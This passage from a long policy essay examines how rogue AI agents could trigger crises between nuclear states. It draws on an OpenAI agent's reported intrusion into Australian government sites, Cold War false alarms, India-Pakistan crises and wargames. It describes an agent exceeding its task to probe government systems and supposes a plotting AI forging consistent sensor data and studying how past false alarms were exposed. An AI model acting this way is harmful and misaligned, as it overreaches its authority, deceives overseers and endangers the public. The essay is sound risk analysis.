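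The Australian government's first statements were also uncertain. Albanese warned that the agent might have affected three other government websites. Marles then said that the agent's contact with those three was normal use of public information. But Transluce had just reported attempted attacks on one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Information Age later wrote that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since notified Australia about a sixth government site. Such revisions are embarrassing between friendly governments, but a rival might conclude from them that the other side was admitting only what it could no longer deny.

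None of these victims is known to have blamed a state. But the developers were all American, and the only government among the victims was an American ally. The targets were also the odd mix one would expect straying AI agents to hit, including a digital library in New Mexico that few intelligence services would choose to attack.

### If the agent had come from a rival

The Lowy Institute article is by Cory Alpert, a University of Melbourne researcher who used to work in the Biden White House. Alpert argues that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation, Australia "would rightfully assume" that an adversary had made a deliberate political choice. In the actual case, nobody suggested that Washington had ordered the intrusion. Australia's alliance with the United States made it easy to believe that Washington hadn't, but Alpert points out that the alliance describes the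 people behind the technology, "not what the technology will do".

This is probably right about how Australia would have reacted, but it is less clear that the assumption would have been justified. If American companies' agents can get into government websites without being told to, Chinese companies' agents presumably can too, and a Chinese agent found among Australian health statistics should raise the same question of whether anyone sent it. Each confirmed accident makes a government's claim that an AI acted alone more believable, whether or not the claim is true.

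Australia could blame OpenAI rather than the US government because it regarded the two as separate. Rival states would find it harder to make that distinction. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so American officials would be slow to treat a Chinese developer as a private company that had made a mistake. Chinese officials could reply that OpenAI has had a contract with the Pentagon since 2025. If a government does not believe that a company in a rival state can act independently of that state's government, it has even less reason to believe that the company's AI can.

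A would also find it harder to accept an offer of evidence. Services Australia could invite OpenAI's engineers to explain what their model had done, but A's air force is unlikely to let B's engineers look at its radar network during a border crisis. Without comparing records from both sides, A may be unable to check B's story.

Alpert also points out that Australia had weeks to investigate the hack, while leaders in a crisis may have minutes to decide whether to respond. If the intrusion had been in A's radar network and B had disclosed it on the same timetable, A would have learned the truth almost three months after its missiles hit B's hackers. Such a late disclosure could even do harm. If B waited 84 days to say that its AI had been inside A's warning network, A would wonder what B had been doing there in the meantime and why it had chosen to speak now.

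For these reasons, Australia's restraint is weak evidence of how rivals would react. It shows that a government can tell a company's mistake from a state's attack when the company confesses, little damage is done, the two countries are friends and there is plenty of time. In a severe crisis, A and B would not be friends and would have little time, and the other two conditions might not hold either.

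### Who decides that an incident is serious

At the end of September 2026, Huxiu reported that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had described the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents as still at the concept stage. Wang, who wrote the Huxiu essay, cites American press reports that the channel would cover only incidents that might seriously threaten national security, such as an AI attacking critical infrastructure. Wang thinks a threshold makes sense, because most AI mishaps do little harm and reporting them would swamp officials. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 306 cases in July, or about ten a day.

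Wang worries about who would apply the threshold. The agreed text does not specify whether each government would judge for itself or the two would decide together. Chinese officials insist on reciprocity, and Wang explains that they fear a definition written by one side would make the arrangement less like a telephone than a rope which that side could pull whenever it liked. For example, Washington could declare any misbehaving Chinese agent a threat to national security and demand an explanation, while treating its own companies' accidents as private business. Wang is a commentator, not an official, but a cautious Chinese negotiator could easily reason the same way.

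The Medicare breach shows how hard it is, even among friends, to agree on how serious an incident is. Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. Marles called the impact minor, and Ciaran Martin could not understand why the case was getting so much attention. OpenAI sent its warning to the inbox for public reports of website flaws, which suggests it saw the breach as a fairly routine security problem.

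Between rivals, such a disagreement could make an innocent state look guilty. In the earlier example of the satellite company, suppose B's officials had known what C was doing. They might not have reported it because they thought it was only a minor theft of computing power. B would then have failed to send the one message that might have convinced A. If A's officers later learned that B had known, they would probably conclude that B was hiding an attack.

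A and B might find it easier to agree on a list of places than on a definition of harm. They could promise to report any AI found in a military or warning network, however little it had done there. But B might not know which networks in A carried warnings, and A would be reluctant to say. A would also seldom be able to check whether B was keeping the promise. As Wang notes, AI companies keep their models and code secret, and no outside body has the right to examine them after an accident, so other governments mostly have to rely on what the company or its government chooses to report.

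## What false alarms show about the danger

Military warning systems have often reported attacks that were not happening, even when no one had tampered with them. A test program, a faulty 46-cent computer chip, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket caused the four best-known false alarms, between 1979 and 1995, and no one fired in response. These cases show how officers behave when warning systems report an attack, though none involved an opponent trying to deceive them.

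### The test attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though President Jimmy Carter was not on board.

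Odom, Brzezinski and Brown told President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that a simulated attack had entered the live warning system by mistake. The satellites and radars also sent data directly to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, where officers saw within a minute that the sensors were working and had detected nothing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

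The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the simulation was part of a test of NORAD's computers and that nobody could reproduce how it reached the live screens. Newspapers had blamed a training tape loaded by accident. The title refers to a story that is now in doubt, at least for this date, and a 3 a.m. call would better fit the alarm of June 1980. In the story, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of about 250 missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was supposedly a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had reported no launches.

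Although the Americans had resolved the false alarm in minutes, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that America's top leaders had not known about it at the time. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that this reply was not satisfactory.

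### A row of twos

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200, and bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, with 220 missiles supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen showed nothing. The alert lasted about half an hour, and the fault came back three days later.

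*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the US Senate, traced the fault to a chip in the machine that prepared NORAD's test messages. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that its lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos at random.

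Officers quickly realised something was wrong because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and screens at different command centres showed different attacks. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and added a screen so its staff could see what it was sending to everyone else. According to a military record published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued new procedures for confirming a warning before moving any forces.

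### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking alarms from a satellite system that had entered service that year. Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

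Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A large red screen showed the word "launch", and the computer rated the alarm's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth. The computer then changed its warning from "launch" to "missile strike".

The likely cause was an unlucky alignment of the satellite, the sun and the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana, which can happen near the equinox (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up and was looking for the heat of rocket exhaust. Its designers had it view the American missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But that night, high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and there was little air above them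 to absorb it. As one cloud after another reflected the sun, the computer counted more launches.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. It showed five missiles, and he expected an American attack to involve hundreds. It had also passed 28 or 29 computer checks so easily that he was suspicious, and colleagues who were watching for missiles by other means saw none. He phoned his superiors and reported a malfunction, though he was not certain and later put the odds at 50-50. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

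Petrov also mentioned that ground radars showed no attack, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Soviet radars would give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, so they would show nothing for about the first 15 minutes even if the attack was real.

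Even later, the radars could not have shown for certain whether the alarm was false. Podvig (2003) explains in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that the network had gaps to the north and north-west. The Soviet military accepted them because a massive attack would have to pass at least some of the radars. Empty screens after 20 minutes would therefore have almost ruled out an attack by hundreds of missiles, but five missiles could have come through the gaps undetected.

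### How close it came to a launch

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces and helped to reconstruct the satellite's error in the Petrov incident, argues that nobody would have launched missiles because of a satellite alarm. His essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) praises Petrov's judgement but disputes the common view that he saved the world. The BBC, for example, wrote that retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had passed on the alarm as real.

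At least three command centres stood between Petrov and a decision, and the alarm probably went up to them automatically. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the steps that would have had to follow before a launch. The General Staff would have arranged a conference call between the country's political and military leaders. If the leaders took the alarm seriously, they could have issued a "preliminary command". Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime, and this command would have connected the system. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch, and might not have retaliated if there had been only one.

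This is a good reason to think that one mistaken officer could not have started a war, but the alarm could still have done harm. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, it could have led to a preliminary command, and Podvig agrees that the threshold for issuing one was not very high. Soviet forces would then have been closer to firing during a very tense autumn, and the Americans might have noticed. Podvig also warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, and that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

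Historians also disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were that autumn. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised using nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2018) finds in Soviet documents that senior people in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its exercises as cover for a first strike. But the historian Simon Miles argues in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was coming. If Miles is right, Petrov's alarm came at a less dangerous time than most accounts suggest.

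### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

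This alarm went higher up the chain of command than the other three, but the evidence was also harder to check. The radars were working and had detected a real rocket. Russia's satellites could watch American missile silos but, as Podvig notes, could not see launches from submarine patrol areas. Satellite data might have reassured Yeltsin that no larger attack was following, but it could not have identified the rocket. It soon became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

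### Luck or good safeguards

After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system had worked as designed, because people had been able to override a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater similarly thought that the alarms of 1980 had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because trained officers had correctly judged the false data at every step.

From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. Only four went to the next level, a threat assessment conference. The causes of those four were a test attack, a faulty chip, a falling piece of a rocket and a Soviet training launch. None reached the highest level, where the president would have joined.

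The political scientist Scott Sagan draws a more worrying conclusion from the same events. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms might have ended differently if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Sagan also thinks that officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a careless employee to admitting they had designed parts of the system badly. The 1979 alarm, for example, came from a test meant to make the computers more reliable.

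Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear alert practices, worried more about what would follow an alarm. In the late 1970s, American war plans began to rely on launching missiles while an attack was under way. Blair argued that this weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack had begun.

Brown himself became less confident. In the U.S. Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the problem with NORAD's computers was "very serious", though he still trusted the people who used them. He also worried that officers might ignore a real alarm after enough false ones.

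The safeguards did work, so luck cannot be the whole explanation. But most of the errors were easy to recognise. Neither the random twos shown to the Americans nor the five missiles reported to the Soviets looked like a real attack. Although 1983 was tense, none of the four alarms happened while the two sides were on the brink of war. The record is good evidence that officers can catch an obvious mistake when they have no other reason to expect an attack, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a convincing deception in a severe crisis.

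### An estimate of the yearly risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate the risk that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that shows how small failures can combine into a disaster. The tree uses "AND" where several things must go wrong together and "OR" where any one of several failures is enough.

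Let $x_i$ be the number of false alarms of type $i$ in a year, and let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that safeguard $j$ fails to stop one. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is

$$x = \sum_i x_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

and the chance of at least one in a year is $1 - e^{-x}$. With invented numbers, suppose that one serious false alarm happens each year, that 1 in 20 reaches the president, and that a president would launch in 1 case out of 10. The rate is then 0.005, or one mistaken launch every 200 years.

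The researchers estimated the frequency of alarms from American records from 1977 to 1983. They assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would most likely happen about once in 50 years and last two to four weeks. Because many of the inputs were uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with different values. The median result was a 0.9% chance of a mistaken launch per year, and the mean was about 2%. Ninety per cent of the results lay between 0.02% and 7%.

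Over 50 years, the lowest of these figures gives about a 1% chance of a mistaken launch, the median 36%, and the highest 97%. The researchers advise paying more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single number.

One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch. If something has never happened in $n$ opportunities, the method in the paper gives it an average probability of

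$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The researchers knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false alarm, Yeltsin's in 1995. From that one case, which did not end in a launch, the model estimates an average launch probability of one in three. The figure mostly reflects how little one case can prove. The model also assumes that Russia's procedures are roughly like America's. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before launching, and Russia still does, then the estimate of the risk from Russia is probably too high. But the researchers note that they may have left out many ways for the system to fail, which would make the estimate too low.

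The researchers also modeled nuclear terrorism and found it much less likely than ordinary errors to cause the most serious kind of false alarm. But they assumed that terrorists attack at random times, which would rarely fall during a crisis, since a three-week crisis every 50 years takes up only about 0.1% of the time. They acknowledge that real attackers might wait for a crisis, as a plotting AI could.

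### When every source has the same fault

The American alarms were easy to recognise as false because a computer showed an attack while the satellites and radars showed none. According to an article on the website of the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Russian research centre, American warning satellites have so far been most useful for showing that nobody had launched anything. An AI that wanted to cause a false alarm would try to make the sources agree.

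Suppose that each of two independent warning channels is wrong once in every 1,000 checks. Both will then be wrong together once in a million. Now suppose that in one check out of 10,000, somebody manages to feed the same false attack into both. If $c$ is the chance of that, the chance of a false agreement becomes roughly

$$p_1 p_2 + c = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}900}$$

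This is about a hundred times higher than before. A third independent channel would reduce the chance of three simultaneous accidents to one in a billion, but it would hardly help against a deceiver that could reach that channel too.

The danger is greater if leaders don't know that the channels are compromised. Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 before the alarm, and both channels would certainly detect a real one. If the channels are independent, their agreement should make the leaders about 91% sure of an attack. If a deceiver can reach both, the same agreement should make them only about 9% sure. Leaders who wrongly assume the channels are independent will be far too confident that an attack is real.

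For each of the historical alarms, a deceiver would have had to hide whatever gave the error away.

| Alarm | What exposed it | What a deceiver would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars detected no missiles | Forge the sensor data as well as NORAD's display |
| June 1980 | The numbers were random, and each command centre saw something different | Show every centre the same realistic attack, with sensor data to match |
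| September 1983 | Only five missiles appeared, and other observers saw none | Invent hundreds of launches, then add radar tracks about 15 minutes later |
| January 1995 | The rocket did not head for Russia | Forge a track towards Russia and signs of a larger attack |

This would be very hard, because the forged radar tracks would have to match the forged launches in time, direction and speed, and the deceiver would have to break into several networks that militaries try to keep separate. The value of $c$ may therefore be much lower than 1 in 10,000. Forging a single intelligence report would be easier, and the report about the Chinese ship shows how far a false report can spread.

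But systems that look separate can depend on the same equipment. In May 2001 a fire at a control centre near Moscow cut Russia off from all four of its working early-warning satellites, leaving it without warning from space for almost four months. The faulty chip of 1980 was in a machine that sent data to several command centres. An intruder does not need to attack every sensor if all the data pass through one building or computer.

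A crisis can also weaken a check against false alarms. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. If each source has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, two would be wrong together about three times in a million. But in a severe crisis, the intelligence may already point to an attack, so one false signal from either the satellites or the radars is enough. The chance of a false result then rises to about 1 in 500.

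According to Blair, NORAD was also prepared during the Cold War to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Under such a rule, an AI could cause a false alarm without forging anything. If C, the AI in the earlier examples, knocked out a warning radar while looking for computing power, the outage and the tension between A and B could together seem to confirm an attack. NORAD's rules may have changed since the Cold War.

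Outside such a crisis, an AI that caused an alarm by accident would probably leave the kind of inconsistencies that exposed the earlier errors. But an AI that intended to deceive could study how people caught those errors, including Petrov's now-famous reasoning about the five missiles.

### What gives leaders more time

If leaders can wait, they can look for a source of information that the deceiver has not reached. Waiting is safer with the forces that Schelling recommended, which can survive an attack and still retaliate. Only some of these forces need to survive. According to an estimate in a Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile launchers would be left after an American attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

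That confidence could disappear if AI became good at finding hidden weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noted this danger after its meeting of experts in February 2026. Putting fewer missiles on alert would not necessarily help either. Podvig (2006) argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russia's forces would still be vulnerable to a first strike.

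Governments could also decide not to launch on warning. The Soviet Union planned this way for decades, but it never explained its procedures to the Americans, and Podvig doubts that they would have believed it. It also built Perimeter, a backup system for sending launch orders, because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has said that it may use nuclear weapons after reliable data show incoming missiles. In 2024, Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the purpose may be to make attackers uncertain, and that the actual procedures may not have changed much.

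A less drastic option is to take missiles off alert part of the time, without letting the other side know when. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, this roughly halves the risk if both countries do it half the time. Both countries could also keep their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the model, this lowers the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. But each would need to convince the other that its submarines had moved, and either could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack from close range.

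More independent warning channels would help against ordinary faults. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a satellite over the Atlantic that could see American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings in both views at once. Protection against deliberate deception requires at least one channel with its own equipment, communications and staff. This is expensive, and a country that requires its channels to agree may be slower to recognise a real attack.

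AI could undo some of that separation. The experts at the February meeting expected it to help combine data from many sensors, which could improve warning but also increase the risk of error. If the same AI system interprets both satellite and radar data, a single fault or intrusion can affect both. Officers would still need to see the original data, as they could in 1979.

### Promises to keep humans in control

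In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, calls the pledge "low-hanging fruit" and, like Singer, doubts that leaders would give up that decision anyway. He mentions one possible exception, Perimeter, which he describes as a system that could launch Russia's remaining missiles automatically after a nuclear attack. Podvig disagrees, citing Soviet documents that indicate the automatic mode never went into operation and a person would still have had to decide.

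Keeping the decision with humans is useful, since people stopped all four false alarms. But they may still lack accurate information or enough time to question it, as in the story of the blank radars.

Ford is more worried that automation bias could lead those who formally keep control to approve whatever a machine recommends, as some reports claim military staff have done when choosing targets for air strikes. Yet Ford also thinks AI could quickly work out the likely consequences of different responses for a president who has only minutes to decide. That would be valuable if the attack were real, but in a false alarm the president would need advice on whether to believe the warning rather than a better choice of targets.

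The proposals from the February meeting go further than the 2024 pledge. They include clear limits on AI in functions related to launching weapons, tests of how such systems fail when someone tries to deceive them, and incident reporting. One participant pointed out that slow decisions can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. But the proposals were options for discussion, and participants did not have to endorse them. The still unexplained understanding between Trump and Xi also goes beyond the pledge, because it covers military decisions in general, not only nuclear ones.

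## How leaders respond to an attack of uncertain origin

The four false alarms killed nobody, so no leader had to answer to an angry public. Leaders do have to after a real attack, and they may not know for weeks who ordered it, or whether anyone did.

India has faced this problem repeatedly, in attacks by militant groups based in Pakistan. These groups are the nearest precedent for an AI that a state hosts but may not command. Pakistan's intelligence service helped build up some of them, but the Pakistani government denies ordering their attacks.

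### India and the militants across the border

| Attack | People killed | India's first use of force | How the crisis ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament in New Delhi, December 2001 | 9 | None, but troops stayed at the border for ten months | Pakistan made promises and India withdrew |
| Mumbai, November 2008 | 166 | None | India suspended talks, and Pakistan arrested some suspects |
| Pulwama, February 2019 | 40 | Air strike after 12 days | Pakistan struck back, then returned a captured pilot |
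| Pahalgam, April 2025 | 26 | Air and missile strikes after 15 days | Ceasefire after four days of fighting |

After the attack on its parliament, India blamed two groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and sent about half a million troops to the border. Its main attacking forces took about three weeks to arrive, which gave Pakistan time to mobilise and the United States time to press both governments. In January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned both groups, and the danger of war seemed to be passing. In May gunmen killed more than 30 people at an Indian army camp in Kaluchak, many of them soldiers' wives and children. Both armies were still in position, and India again prepared to attack. It held back after Musharraf promised the United States that he would stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir.

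India had much better evidence after the Mumbai attack. It captured one of the ten gunmen and had recordings of their phone calls to handlers in Pakistan. Even so, the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, decided against using force. Shivshankar Menon, then the foreign ministry's top official, at first wanted to retaliate. He later wrote that restraint was right, partly because a strike would have united Pakistan behind its army and led the world to see the attack as another dispute between the two countries.

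While the gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a phone call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then reached the real minister, who had made no such call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. If so, a prisoner with a mobile phone had tried a deception much like Panda's forged message on a nuclear power. It led to nothing beyond the alert because a third government could check with the real minister.

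India responded to the Pulwama bombing with its first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. Pakistan bombed open ground in Indian Kashmir the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. In the confusion, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, later wrote that each side told him it believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons. Pakistan returned the pilot within days, and the fighting stopped.

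In 2025 it was less clear who had attacked. A group called the Resistance Front claimed the killings at Pahalgam, then withdrew the claim and said hackers had posted it. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation. India struck nine sites on 7 May without waiting for one, and the two countries exchanged drone, missile and air attacks until 10 May. That day, according to Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, social media users spread AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, along with fake satellite images of wrecked airfields. The paper argues that such a forgery need not convince anyone, as long as it makes caution feel like weakness. Both governments agreed to a ceasefire within hours, so the forgery did not stop leaders who already wanted to end the fighting.

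India held back after the Mumbai attack, which was the deadliest and the one for which it had the strongest proof, but fought for four days after an attack that killed 26 people. Neither the death toll nor the quality of the evidence explains these responses. After Mumbai, India's leaders spent years looking for ways to hit Pakistan without starting a full-scale war, and each strike probably led voters to expect more the next time.

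Prime Minister Narendra Modi said after the 2025 fighting that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Under a policy like that, A might not care whether B had ordered C's attack. But governments have some choice about whom to blame. When a car exploded near Delhi's Red Fort that November and killed more than a dozen people, the Indian cabinet called it terrorism but did not name Pakistan.

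A would have less reason to suspect B than India had to suspect Pakistan, unless B had spent decades supporting rogue AI systems. In other ways, A and B would be worse off than India and Pakistan. Pakistan could ban a group, arrest its leaders or hand back a pilot, and India could present each of these as a success. B can't arrest C and may have no other concession to offer. The United States also helped calm all four crises. If A and B were the United States and China, no stronger power could do the same for them.

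### Two stray missiles

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile during maintenance. It flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. India admitted the mistake two days later, after Pakistan's military had announced the crash. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. India refused a joint investigation and dismissed three air force officers that August.

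In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan had reasons to doubt that it was an attack, because the missile was alone and carried no warhead, and relations that month were no worse than usual. The same missile would have been much harder to dismiss as an accident in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing missiles at Pakistan.

The second missile landed on 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing about 90 missiles at Ukraine. It killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed Russia. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Poland is a NATO member, so a Russian attack on it could have obliged the United States to respond. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces and considered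 calling for formal talks with its allies.

Within hours President Joe Biden said that the missile's path made it unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day Poland and NATO said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and the Associated Press withdrew its story. This is some evidence against Panda's idea of using an ally to draw in its protector, because here the protector slowed the response. But NATO was already watching the skies over Ukraine closely. A missile's path can also reveal its origin within hours, whereas investigators of past cyberattacks have needed days or weeks to identify the source.

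### Whether people mind less if the weapon is a computer

Real crises differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what made leaders fight, but an experiment can change one thing at a time. In slides published by NSI (2018), a research company that advises the US military, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider described a survey of Americans about an attack on a US power plant. Its nine versions combined three means of attack (cyberattack, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons) with three results (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Schneider wanted to know how many people would support air strikes in response.

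Kreps and Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same harm. They described cyberspace as a "firebreak", a gap that escalation does not easily cross. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later article, notes that the reason is unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism.

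Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that support for air strikes rose sharply when a cyberattack killed Americans. When the two main US parties agreed on who was responsible, support rose less, but it rose for a wider range of responses.

In another experiment, 800 online participants chose a response themselves. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted to go further, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). In a related wargame, players acting as China's leaders also preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

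These results suggest that the public would not push A's leaders into a war over blank radar screens if nobody had died. But generals may see the loss of radar as much more dangerous than the public does, and governments have occasionally answered cyberattacks with military force. In May 2019 Israel said that it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas, then bombed the building where it said the hackers worked. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so one more bombing was a small escalation. A strike on B's hackers could seem similarly small to A's leaders during a crisis between A and B.

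The experiments also did not test whether people would forgive an attack that no human had ordered, which is the question that matters most for a rogue AI. They measured how people feel about cyberattacks.

### Teams that could hack a rival's nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people behave when cyberattacks threaten the systems that control nuclear weapons. They ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, in countries including the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state. In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the region. In the second, the neighbour invades and prepares its nuclear forces.

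The researchers gave some teams an "exploit", a way of hacking the neighbour's command system that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons. They gave some teams a "vulnerability", which meant that the neighbour could do the same to them.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
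| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Many players in the vulnerable teams said that the vulnerability had made them more cautious, since they could not be sure that their own weapons would work. Schelling's reasoning suggests that these teams should have been the dangerous ones. The exploit was more dangerous, as teams that had one often combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. About 30% of the teams without an exploit added one to their plans in the second scenario anyway.

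This suggests that a plotting AI might do more harm by helping A than by frightening it. If C gave A's hackers a way into B's nuclear command, A might become confident enough to attack. Accidents may be somewhat less worrying, because leaders who found C in their own command system might hold back.

Some vulnerable teams, however, chose a worse solution than holding back: they let junior officers launch nuclear weapons, or planned to let machines do it. One team told its officers to retaliate after any successful attack on the command system, even a cyberattack. Under such an order, an AI looking for computing power could cause a nuclear launch without any further decision by the country's leaders.

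The game was simpler than a real crisis. The teams had no live opponent, they always knew who their enemy was, and only about 16% of the players were nuclear experts. The researchers also made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. If doubts about their own weapons made these players cautious, doubts about the attacker's identity might do the same, but the game did not test that.

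### When machines make some of the moves

In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, both sides used large numbers of autonomous weapons, and the weapons' speed led to inadvertent escalation. According to an account from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the United States and Japan faced China near disputed islands. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American players could not understand why. After the blockade failed, China sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

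In the wargame, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led step by step to an attack on people. China's players may have thought that attacking uncrewed targets was safe, and a real case gives that idea some support. In June 2019 Donald Trump called off air strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate when the drone had no crew. RAND concluded that escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are at risk.

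A rogue AI would fit that description badly for A, because A's people could die but C has nobody aboard. It would also be even harder to understand than China's destroyer, because the American players knew whose ship that was and could assume it served some Chinese purpose. But this was a single game, and other players might have ignored the destroyer.

### An exercise about AI agents that nobody controls

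*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of the problem, an exercise run four times at RAND. About 50 people, including 17 current or former government officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

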